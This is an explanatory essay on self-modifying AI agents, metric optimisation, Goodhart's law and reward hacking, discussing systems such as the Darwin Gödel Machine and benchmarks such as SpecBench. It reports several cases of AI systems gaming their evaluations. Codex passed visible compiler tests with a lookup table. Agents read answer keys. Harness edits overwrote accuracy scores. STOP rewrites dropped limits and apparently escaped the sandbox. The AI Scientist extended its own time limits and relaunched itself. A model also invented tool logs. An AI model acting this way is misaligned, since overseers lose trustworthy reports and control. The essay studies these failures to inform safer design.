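# Performance Optimisation and Predictable Control in Systems That Modify Themselves Against a Metric

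## How a system modifies itself against a metric

A self-modifying system is a computer program that changes parts of itself and uses the changed parts in its later work. Most of those that researchers build today are agents. An agent combines a large language model, which is a neural network that produces text and code, with a harness, which is the ordinary software that lets the model act on a computer. The harness runs the model, gives it tools and a memory, and records its results. An agent that writes code well enough can rewrite its own harness. Most current systems keep or discard these rewrites mainly according to a metric, a measured score that is typically the share of test tasks the rewritten agent solves.

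The idea of self-improving machines is much older than language models. I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that design more capable successors, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the attempts to build one. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, in the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could alter and test, though its success depended heavily on a human user who read the output and discarded unproductive rules. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be an improvement. The early programs also had to search through a vast number of possible low-level changes. A language model can read a program and suggest a change that has some chance of working, and the field has grown as a result. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues,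 2026) catalogues 108 methods for agents that write software, including two from 2023 and 75 from 2026, with the third quarter of 2026 still incomplete.

### The loop

A round of self-modification has four steps.

1. Propose an edit. The system reads the records of its earlier runs, finds something that went wrong, and writes a change (or a batch of changes) to some part of itself. Sometimes a second model does this on its behalf.
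2. Score the edited version. It works through a set of tasks, and a grading program turns the results into a number.
3. Accept or reject. An acceptance rule decides whether the edited version survives.
4. Pass it on. The survivor becomes a starting point for later edits, either alone or alongside older versions.

Zhou and colleagues write the third step in symbols, where $A_t$ is the agent after $t$ rounds and $A'$ is the edited candidate. If the candidate passes the acceptance rule, $A_{t+1} = A'$; otherwise, $A_{t+1} = A_t$.

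The rule for accepting an edit matters a lot, and it differs between systems. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) compares the rules in use. Meta-Harness keeps whichever candidate scores highest on its development tasks. Self-Harness requires a gain on the training tasks and no loss on a separate validation set. HarnessBank also checks that the new code ran, since an edit that never executes can pass by luck.

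The goal behind all of them is easy to write down. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, define the designer's problem as finding the update strategy $f$ that maximises

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n} U(\Pi_j, \mathcal{T}_j),$$

where $\Pi_j$ is the version of the system that meets task $\mathcal{T}_j$ and $U$ gives its performance as a single number. That number may combine several measurements, such as accuracy and completion time, but whatever the designers leave out of $U$ has no place in the problem.

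### What the edits change

The deepest edits change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Only 14 of the 108 methods in Zhou and colleagues' catalogue mainly change the weights. Agent-RLVR, for example, turns the results of software tests into rewards and trains the model on them. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower, more lasting and harder to reverse than changes to the surrounding software. This probably partly explains the low count.

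The largest group, 51 methods, edits the model's instructions, memory, stored skills and tools. SWE-Exp, for example, keeps a bank of lessons from successful and failed code repairs. More memory does not always help. CTIM-Rover added memories from earlier tasks to an existing agent and did no better than that agent without them. The remaining 43 methods change how the work is organised, often by rewriting harness code. Shah and Kathrotia found that different systems keep arriving at much the same changes, such as a check that stops the agent from quitting before it has tested its work, or a counter that breaks a loop of identical failing commands.

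Some systems also write tests. In Self-Play SWE-RL, a single agent plants bugs in a code repository, writes the test changes that specify them, and learns by repairing the bugs. However, Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the tests that decide acceptance in read-only storage outside the agent's reach. The improvement procedure itself consists of the instructions and code that produce the edits, and most systems keep at least part of it fixed.

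### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which all four steps are easy to follow. The system keeps the aim of Schmidhuber's design but replaces the proof with a trial on a benchmark. It also keeps many variants alive, an idea borrowed from biological evolution. The deliberately simple starting agent had a frozen language model (one whose weights never change), a command line, and a file editor that could only show or overwrite whole files.

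Every version that survives goes into an archive, and the system starts each round by drawing a parent from it at random. An agent's odds of being drawn depend on the share of benchmark tasks it solves, $\alpha_i$, and the number of working children it already has, $n_i$.

$$p_i \;\propto\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

The first factor favours high scorers and the second favours agents with few descendants. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20% (0.047). Every agent in the archive keeps a weight above zero.

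Once the program has picked a parent, a second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log from a task the parent failed, and the official tests for that task, which the agent never sees while working. The second model then writes up one general improvement as a bug report, and the parent implements it in its own code to produce the child.

Scoring is expensive, so it is done in stages. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, each child first tries 10 tasks, mainly to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two goes on to the full 200. A 60-task evaluation cost about $350, and a run of 80 rounds took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

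A child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it does not beat its parent. Of the children, 51.3% kept the ability to edit a codebase. The system uses the score afterwards, to choose parents. The best agent's ancestors include versions from rounds 4 and 56 that scored worse than their own parents. A rule requiring improvement at every step would have rejected these versions.

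After 80 rounds the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. OpenHands, the strongest hand-built open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the self-modifying agent's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The edits that produced these gains were the sort a competent engineer would add. For example, the editing tool could now show selected lines and replace a given string, and the agent made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

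To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the newest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

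With an editor that never improves, the agent still gains 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. Letting the agent modify the editor too adds the other 11, so self-reference contributes to the gain but accounts for the smaller share. Without the archive, the agent barely improves, because one bad edit burdens every later version. The paper reports repeat runs only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the SWE-bench results deserve a bit more caution.

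On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the subset that the loop used for scoring but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored practically the same on both. Some of the gain on the subset therefore did not extend to the rest of the benchmark.

Some of the improvement carried over to other models and benchmarks. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0%. With o3-mini the gap was narrower, at 33.0% against 23.0%. The same agent also beat the starting agent on Polyglot, a benchmark it had never been run on (28.9% against 14.2%), and the best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench against the starting agent's 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence of general skill, which seems fair for the SWE-bench agent. But when they moved the Polyglot agent to two other models,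 its advantage over the starting agent was only 1.3 and 1.2 points, which looks more like the result of edits that suited one model.

### What later systems do

Those results come from 2025 and from models that are now well behind the frontier. The system was also only partly self-modifying. The agent could rewrite its own code, but the archive, the choice of parents, the scoring and the prompt used to get the next improvement from o1 stayed fixed. The prompt was about coding, and the design assumes that an agent that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at editing itself. This is plausible when both tasks are programming, but not when the agent's task is reviewing papers.

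*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption. Its program contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can edit both the task agent and itself. It starts from little more than a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The program cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of rounds, nor can it change how parents are selected, except in one preliminary experiment. The paper says these limits are there for safety, to prevent gaming and to keep runs comparable.

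The extra freedom gave no measurable benefit on coding. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain much like that of the older Darwin Gödel Machine. It did help on other tasks, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper. There the median test score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71, while the Darwin Gödel Machine in its original form stayed at 0. This gain looks larger than it is, because the initial agent scored 0 for giving answers in the wrong format. When the researchers rewrote the older system's fixed prompt by hand for the new task, that system scored 0.59, which is not significantly worse than 0.71.

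The transfer test is better evidence. Zhang and colleagues took programs that had evolved on paper review and robot training, froze their meta agents, and had them improve an agent for grading olympiad mathematics. In 50 rounds the median score rose from 0 to 0.63, while the original meta agent produced a median gain of 0. Transplanting only the evolved meta agent gave 0.62 and transplanting only the task agent gave 0.10, so the procedure for making edits had improved in a way that carried over to a new subject. The advantage was mostly a head start, though. After 200 rounds with the meta agent free to change again, the transplanted programs reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that chance could explain.

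*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) uses a simpler method with stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol starts from a 49-line harness and works through 60 tasks from five benchmarks. It then reads the complete records and rewrites the harness it is running on, and the cycle repeats five times with fresh tasks. A new version replaces the old one if it runs and stays within a budget of added lines, without any comparison of their scores.

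Xu measured the outcome on held-out tasks, which the system never sees while it is editing. The average score rose from 55.7% to 60.6%, about level with the 59.6% of Codex, the harness that OpenAI's engineers built. Almost all of the gain came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out, and the share of wrong answers did not fall. The score of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 46.5% to 37.2%. In its first round, Luna added a routine that deleted old conversation to save space. The routine deleted information the model needed, and runs grew longer. Luna responded over the next three rounds by cutting the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. A rule that compared scores might well have caught this.

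### What the loop selects for

An office mail filter might rewrite its own rules every night and keep the changes that reduce spam complaints from staff. The metric is the number of complaints. The intended goal is for people to get the mail they need and little else. Predictability is how well the office manager can say today what tomorrow's filter will do with a message unlike any in its tests, such as an invoice from a new supplier. Controllability is whether the manager can switch the filter off, restore last week's rules, or correct a single rule and have the correction survive the next rewrite.

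Suppose the filter generates two candidates in one night. One is a list of twenty readable rules and leads to three complaints a week. The other deletes everything from unknown senders and leads to two, because nobody complains about mail they never saw. The filter adopts the second because it leads to fewer complaints. If both led to three, the metric would not favour the readable one.

The Darwin Gödel Machine works the same way, and its formula for choosing parents makes this easy to check. The only quantities in it are the score and the number of working children, and the only other hurdle is the ability to edit code. Two agents that match on these have the same chance of leaving descendants, even if one is a ten-line change that anybody can follow and the other a tangle that resists correction. The intended goal can still benefit, as long as it happens to rise with the score. Predictability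 and controllability have no term at all. (In Xu's system the metric itself plays no part in acceptance. It reaches the next version only through the score records that the model reads.)

Zhou and colleagues define two quantities that make the gap more precise. One is the average change in score that an edit brings. The other is

$$\delta_t(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\big|P_{\text{new}}(a \mid x) - P_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)\big|,$$

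where $P_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)$ and $P_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)$ are the chances that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$ before and after the edit. This distance runs from 0, when the edit changes nothing there, to 1, when the two versions never act alike. An edit can barely move the score and still have a large $\delta_t$ in situations that the benchmark does not contain. A rule that looks only at the score puts no limit on that, so whatever people had learned about the old version may not hold for the new one.

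Engineers can add limits by hand, such as Xu's budget of new lines. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the loop maximise its success rate subject to a cap on running costs and a check that nothing has got worse on a validation set. However, that check is a second score, and it covers only what the validation tasks cover. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues examined, 99 use the outcomes of running code to make or choose their edits, and only 5 use human judgements.

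Zhang and colleagues warn that edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine "optimized solely for benchmark performance" might introduce vulnerabilities or behaviour at odds with human intentions even while the score rises, and that the selection loop could amplify the fault from one generation to the next. As safeguards outside that loop, they ran the system in isolated environments with strict time limits and kept the whole archive open to inspection. They also suggest that the loop could improve safety if the evaluation measured it, and they made a first attempt at this with hallucination, a model's tendency to present invented things as fact.

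## Why a higher score can mean a worse result

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording, from 1997, is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both are now called Goodhart's law. A self-modification loop applies this pressure in every round, because the score determines which edits are kept or which versions are modified further.

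### Four ways for the score and the goal to separate

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the collapse, which the law does not explain. The mechanisms often occur together, and a coding agent that rewrites itself to pass more test tasks can run into all four.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise and affects any inexact metric. A version's score depends partly on its ability and partly on luck with the particular tasks, so a loop that keeps the top-scoring version tends to keep a lucky one.

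In extremal Goodhart, the metric tracks the goal within the range people have observed but not beyond it. Among ordinary programs, those whose tests run more of the code are probably sounder. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes an agent told to maximise test coverage, which writes tests that run the lines without checking the logic. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that such failures are harder to anticipate than noise because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning.

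Causal Goodhart can arise when the metric and the goal are correlated only because a third factor causes both. Careful engineering produces both correct code and many unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program). If an agent adds unit tests to itself because well-tested agents have done well, it gets the tests without the careful engineering. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem with answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no more informative.

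Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own objective. In a self-modification loop, that party is the model that writes the edits. It may find ways to raise the score that the designers never considered, including changing the evaluator itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this variant out because its models were too weak for it, but newer models are not. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes prompt-rewriting loops used commercially for work such as contract analysis. Agents in these loops reached a 100% pass rate by reading answer keys stored in their environment, while their true capability was 68%.

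### How much of a winning score is luck

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let $U$ now stand for a version's true ability and $V$ for its score, both measured from the average of all versions, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error, so that $V = U + \varepsilon$. Suppose that ability and error are independent and that each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), with variances $\sigma_U^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. For Gaussian quantities like these, the best estimate of $U$ from $V$ is a straight line through zero, and its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of $V$. The covariance is just $\sigma_U^2$, because the error has nothing to do with ability. The variance of $V$ is $\sigma_U^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Therefore

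$$E[U \mid V=v] \;=\; v\cdot\frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_U^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

If ability and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A version that scores 10 points above the mean is then expected to be 5 points better than the mean, with the other 5 points due to error. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, since anyone who knows the two variances can shrink the score accordingly. If every version faces the same amount of noise, shrinking the scores doesn't change their ranking, so the top scorer is still the best bet, although its expected ability is lower than its score suggests.

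Keeping the higher-scoring version can make the system worse when most edits do harm. Suppose the average edit lowers true ability by 5 points, and ability and error again vary equally. An edit that scores 3 points above the current version is 8 points above the average edit, and on average half of that lead is real. Its expected true effect is −5 + 4, a loss of 1 point, but a rule that keeps whatever scores higher would accept it. In this example, an edit must score more than 5 points above the current version before we can expect it to improve true ability.

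Luck also grows with the number of candidates. Imagine 80 versions of an agent, all with exactly the same ability, a 40% chance of solving any task. Each works through 60 tasks. The standard error of a score, its typical distance from the true 40%, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{60}} \approx 0.063,$$

or about 6.3 points. The largest of 80 independent Gaussian draws lies on average about 2.4 standard errors above the mean, so the best version will score about 55%, which is 15 points too high. Nothing has improved. With 600 tasks per version the standard error falls to 2 points and the winner's excess to about 5. It is cheaper to retest only the winner, on tasks that played no part in choosing it. Its expected score there is 40%, although 60 fresh tasks would still leave an error of 6.3 points either way.

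The numbers 80 and 60 are close to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the example only illustrates selection and does not estimate any system's error. Real versions differ in ability, inherit code from one another and face the same tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine went on to test its leading versions on 200 tasks. If the true abilities of the 80 versions also had a spread of 6.3 points, the top score would be about 22 points above average, and half of that lead would reflect greater ability.

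*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in working loops. Small Qwen models, which are open language models, rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school maths problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of test items. The researchers also checked the results on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task, so harmful edits were the norm.

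When the loops chose using 16 items, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a smaller experiment, a newer model started from an already competent instruction. With 16 items, its loops' scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two sorting tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

Stricter acceptance rules did no better over whole runs than the lenient rule of keeping any edit that scores higher. Choosing an edit on half of the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below the lenient rule, a difference within the noise. Hu and Tang suggest that the lenient rule is stricter than it looks because luck has already raised the current instruction's score on the reused items, and a new instruction must beat that raised score. They did not isolate this effect. More test items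 produced better instructions for sorting questions, where the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but not for maths.

A separate check on progress did work. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used took a tenth of the evaluation budget and removed the average bias. The typical error of a reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, still about as large as many of the gains. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues for estimating how the whole procedure performs on new tasks, instead of quoting the winner's score on the tasks used to select it. Hu and Tang's loops edited only instructions, and agents that rewrite their own code could behave differently.

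### When extreme scores carry no gain

So far, a higher score has always meant a higher expected ability, even if the difference was smaller than it looked. That depends on large errors being extremely rare, as they are under a bell curve. Some errors have a heavy tail, so huge values are far more common. Suppose an agent rewrites itself to run faster, and the metric is the measured speed-up. Its edits make it at most three times faster, but one edit in a thousand triggers a timer fault and is recorded as a thousandfold speed-up. Any version that scores above 100 does so because of the fault, and these versions are no faster on average than the rest.

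Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. (They use the letters the other way round, with $U$ for the score.) They assume that the error is independent of the true value, that the true value has a finite average, and that very large true values are sufficiently rarer than very large errors. The errors must also be subexponential, which roughly means that when two of them add up to something enormous, a single huge error is almost always responsible. Then

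$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[U \mid V \ge t] \;=\; E[U].$$

Keeping only the versions with extreme scores can be, in the limit, no better than picking at random. But if the error is independent of the true value and has tails as thin as a bell curve's, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the score threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. It proves that the tail of the discrepancy between the score and the true value determines which form applies.

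Most coding agents use a pass rate as their metric, which cannot exceed 100%, so strictly speaking its error has no heavy tail. The theorem is more relevant to speed-ups, profits and learned rewards. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models (networks trained to predict human ratings), and the tails looked mostly thin.

The assumption that error is independent of true value is probably the shakier one, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the error averages zero at every level of true value, but is large for middling outputs and absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors, so the true value stays ordinary however high the score rises, even though the tails are thin.

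Heavy tails also weaken an obvious safeguard for systems that update their own weights, which is to limit how far each update may move the model's behaviour. Engineers usually measure this change by KL divergence, which gauges how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores have a heavy tail, then for any average score and any limit on KL divergence, however tight, some update reaches that score within that limit. The update shifts a tiny probability, $c/t$, onto outputs that score above $t$. This raises the average score by at least about $c$, and the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. If true value has a thin tail, such an update adds almost no true value. The proof shows that these updates exist, but training might well find a different one.

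### What the metric leaves out

A metric can also go wrong without noise, by omitting things that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with $L$ valuable attributes and a metric that depends on only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the system raises the metric as far as it can. If the system settles at some final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to improve something the metric counts, so it would not have settled.

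One published example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and users' limited attention keeps the sum of the attributes' squares at or below 100. The metric covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose the two measured attributes start at 1 each and the two omitted ones at 7 each, with a minimum of 0, and the measured pair grows while the omitted pair shrinks.

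| Stage | Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Metric | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The metric rises throughout, but the true value rises only during the first half. Anyone who checked at the midpoint would have concluded that the metric was good.

A minimum of 0 limits the damage here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value eventually falls below any given level under two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which holds, for instance, when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second is that some attribute omitted from the score can fall far enough. A self-modifying agent's score typically omits readable code and ease of correction. The theorem would predict their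 decline only if they compete with the score for something scarce, such as running time or lines of code.

As a remedy, the paper also proposes that people regularly replace the metric with one that covers whatever currently matters most. Each stage can then bring a real improvement, provided that the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the pace at which people review the metric, and does not interfere when they change it. The system therefore has to be controllable from the start.

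Is there a metric that is incomplete but still safe to optimise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the question a precise form. They work with policies, rules that set how likely a system is to take each action in each situation. Write $J_G(\pi)$ for how well policy $\pi$ serves the intended goal and $J_M(\pi)$ for its expected score. The metric is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

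$$J_G(\pi) < J_G(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_M(\pi) > J_M(\pi').$$

In other words, moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the score and makes the result worse.

A cleaning robot works in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner when clean. A metric that counts only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth more. A metric that counts the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse result above a better one, even though it leaves out the kitchen, unless the robot can act on a coin toss. Cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails scores 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5. The metric ranks this above cleaning only the kitchen, which scores 0 but is worth 1.

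The coin toss matters because of a general theorem. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every small adjustment to the probabilities around some policy, a metric is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or when one of the two is constant. This is because the metric and the goal are both weighted sums of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so each has a single direction of steepest increase. If the two directions differ at all, some small step raises one value and lowers the other. Considering only policies with nearly the best possible score does not help, because that set still contains such adjustments.

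With a finite list of policies, however, a non-trivial unhackable metric that differs from the goal exists whenever the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition as a slight correction to the original theorem.) The theorem guarantees only that a suitable metric exists for a known list. A run of a self-modifying system produces finitely many versions, but designers must choose the metric before they know which versions will appear.

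Both theorems assume a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One misranked pair is enough to make a metric hackable, even if the difference is negligible or no search would ever find the pair. So a hackable metric may cause no trouble in practice, and how often it does has to be determined by experiment.

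### Code that passes its tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents' code falls short of what its test scores suggest. It includes the text of their earlier workshop paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, in which three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) improved programs over 100 steps. Like a self-modifying system, the agents proposed edits, scored them and built on the best, but the code they rewrote was not their own.

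The workshop study gave each task a public score, which the agent could see, and a private score that measured the real objective. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark of small programs that run on graphics chips, the public score was the program's speed in isolation and the private one was the training speed of a whole neural network that used it. On 10 optimisation problems from ALE-Bench, the public score covered a few test cases and the private one covered the full set. The study counted a run as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not.

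By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs were reward hacking. On KernelBench the figure grew with the length of the search, from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100. The rise makes sense if agents find most of the genuine improvements early and later steps turn up more exploits. The levels are less certain, because the paper describes the 26.4% and 57.8% figures both as a hacking rate and as a gap between public and private success, and 57.8% is well below the overall 73.8%. The definition is also broad, so a program that really does run twice as fast counts as hacking if it accounts for too little of the training time to make a difference.

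Zhao and colleagues also tried self-critique, in which the model reviewed its run history at certain points for signs of hacking. Any warning went into its later prompts. The tests and the score stayed the same.

| When the model reviewed its run | Hacking on KernelBench | Hacking on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
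| After each step with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each new best score cut hacking by 19 points on KernelBench but raised it by 21 on ALE-Bench. There is no obvious reason for a probability of 15% to help when 10% and 20% do not, so the KernelBench improvements need to be reproduced before anyone relies on them.

SpecBench, the later version, uses much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The held-out tests combine the same features and add no requirements beyond the specification. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test might need all three in one query. The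 reward hacking gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

Every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, so those tests hardly distinguished good programs from bad ones. The held-out scores varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between the two scores. The gap also widened with program size. The gap's 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code (the abstract gives 28). But size explains only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches did not close the gap and in several settings widened it. The main agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

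In the most striking case, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The resulting program looked up each input and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

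Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed to work together. One database passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. This is hacking only in a loose sense, since the agent may have been unable to do better, but the visible test score still misleads the designers.

Adding harder visible tests helped only in some cases. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler task it grew by 25. They also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. Its developers had relied on a respected suite of more than 900 test programs, all of which the compiler passed. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of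 the gap came from invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. A C compiler should reject these, but this one accepted them, and the developers' suite did not include tests for that.

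## Edits that change the measurement instead of the ability

Codex used a table of stored outputs to pass the compiler tests without altering them. The tests ran as designed, and the score was an accurate count of those passed. A system that edits its own harness can also change how its results are recorded. The grading program often reads logs or results files that the harness writes, so an edit to the code that writes them can raise the score without changing the agent's ability.

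*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes a large, mostly harmless change in which two lines overwrite the agent's overall accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it. This is an example of harness tampering, which the paper defines as edits that corrupt how versions are run, scored, recorded, chosen or passed on. A real improvement might add a few points after a lot of work, whereas this edit sets the score to the maximum at once, and an acceptance rule that reads the saved number cannot distinguish between them. Such tampering is often possible because, as Shah and Kathrotia point out, experiments are simpler to set up when the grading scripts, tests and logs are all in the agent's own workspace.

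### Two early cases

Researchers saw hints of the problem when self-modifying programs were still quite weak. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite a short program whose job was to improve other programs. The program had limits on how often it could call the model and the scoring function. When the researchers did not strictly enforce these limits, most versions stayed within them at first, but versions that exceeded them scored better, so the loop favoured those. Rewrites also often dropped the written limits, supposedly for "simplification". In a separate test of 10,000 rewrites, 0.42% of GPT-4's appeared to bypass the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what code can do, and a written warning did not lower the rate.

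One rewrite reached an accuracy of over 1000%. The scoring code counted the matches between predictions and correct answers and divided by the number of test items, $n$, but the rewritten program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. If the predictions form a column and the answers a row, for example, the software compares every prediction with every answer. That makes $n^2$ comparisons instead of $n$, so the score can exceed 100% and no longer measures accuracy. The error appears to be accidental, but a loop that keeps the highest-scoring program would still select this one.

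*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the processes multiplied until a person stepped in. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the system, still lists both incidents and describes the sandboxing as minimal.

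### The hallucination experiment

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the clearest published case. When the context grew very long, its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to write out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. One log contains an invented test run for Django, a web framework, in which six tests pass in 0.001 seconds. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, explains in its article *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log becomes part of the agent's context, and the agent then proceeds as if its changes had passed the tests.

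Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault. They kept the setup of their main experiment but used a new metric. They tested each version on only three SWE-bench tasks, since a version that invents tool use on one task will probably do so on others. On each task, a version could earn up to 1 point for a log free of invented tool use. It could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model, but only if the log contained no invented tool use. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

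The detector relied on special markers. Whenever the agent ran a tool, its code wrote these markers into the log along with the tool's name, input and result. The model was not supposed to write them, so a marker in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the checking function from the agent, but the agent could still edit the code that wrote the markers, because that code was part of the agent. The only protection for the markers was an instruction to leave them alone.

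The run lasted 150 rounds. Version 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. Full marks on two tasks and 1 point on the third would give that average. The edits leading up to it first improved the logging of tool calls, to make invented ones easier to spot. They then tried remedies such as deleting a claimed tool call from the text when no tool had run. Deleting these claims keeps invented results out of the agent's later steps, though the model may go on inventing them. Zhang and colleagues judge that version 96 solved the problem to some extent, and without hacking the metric.

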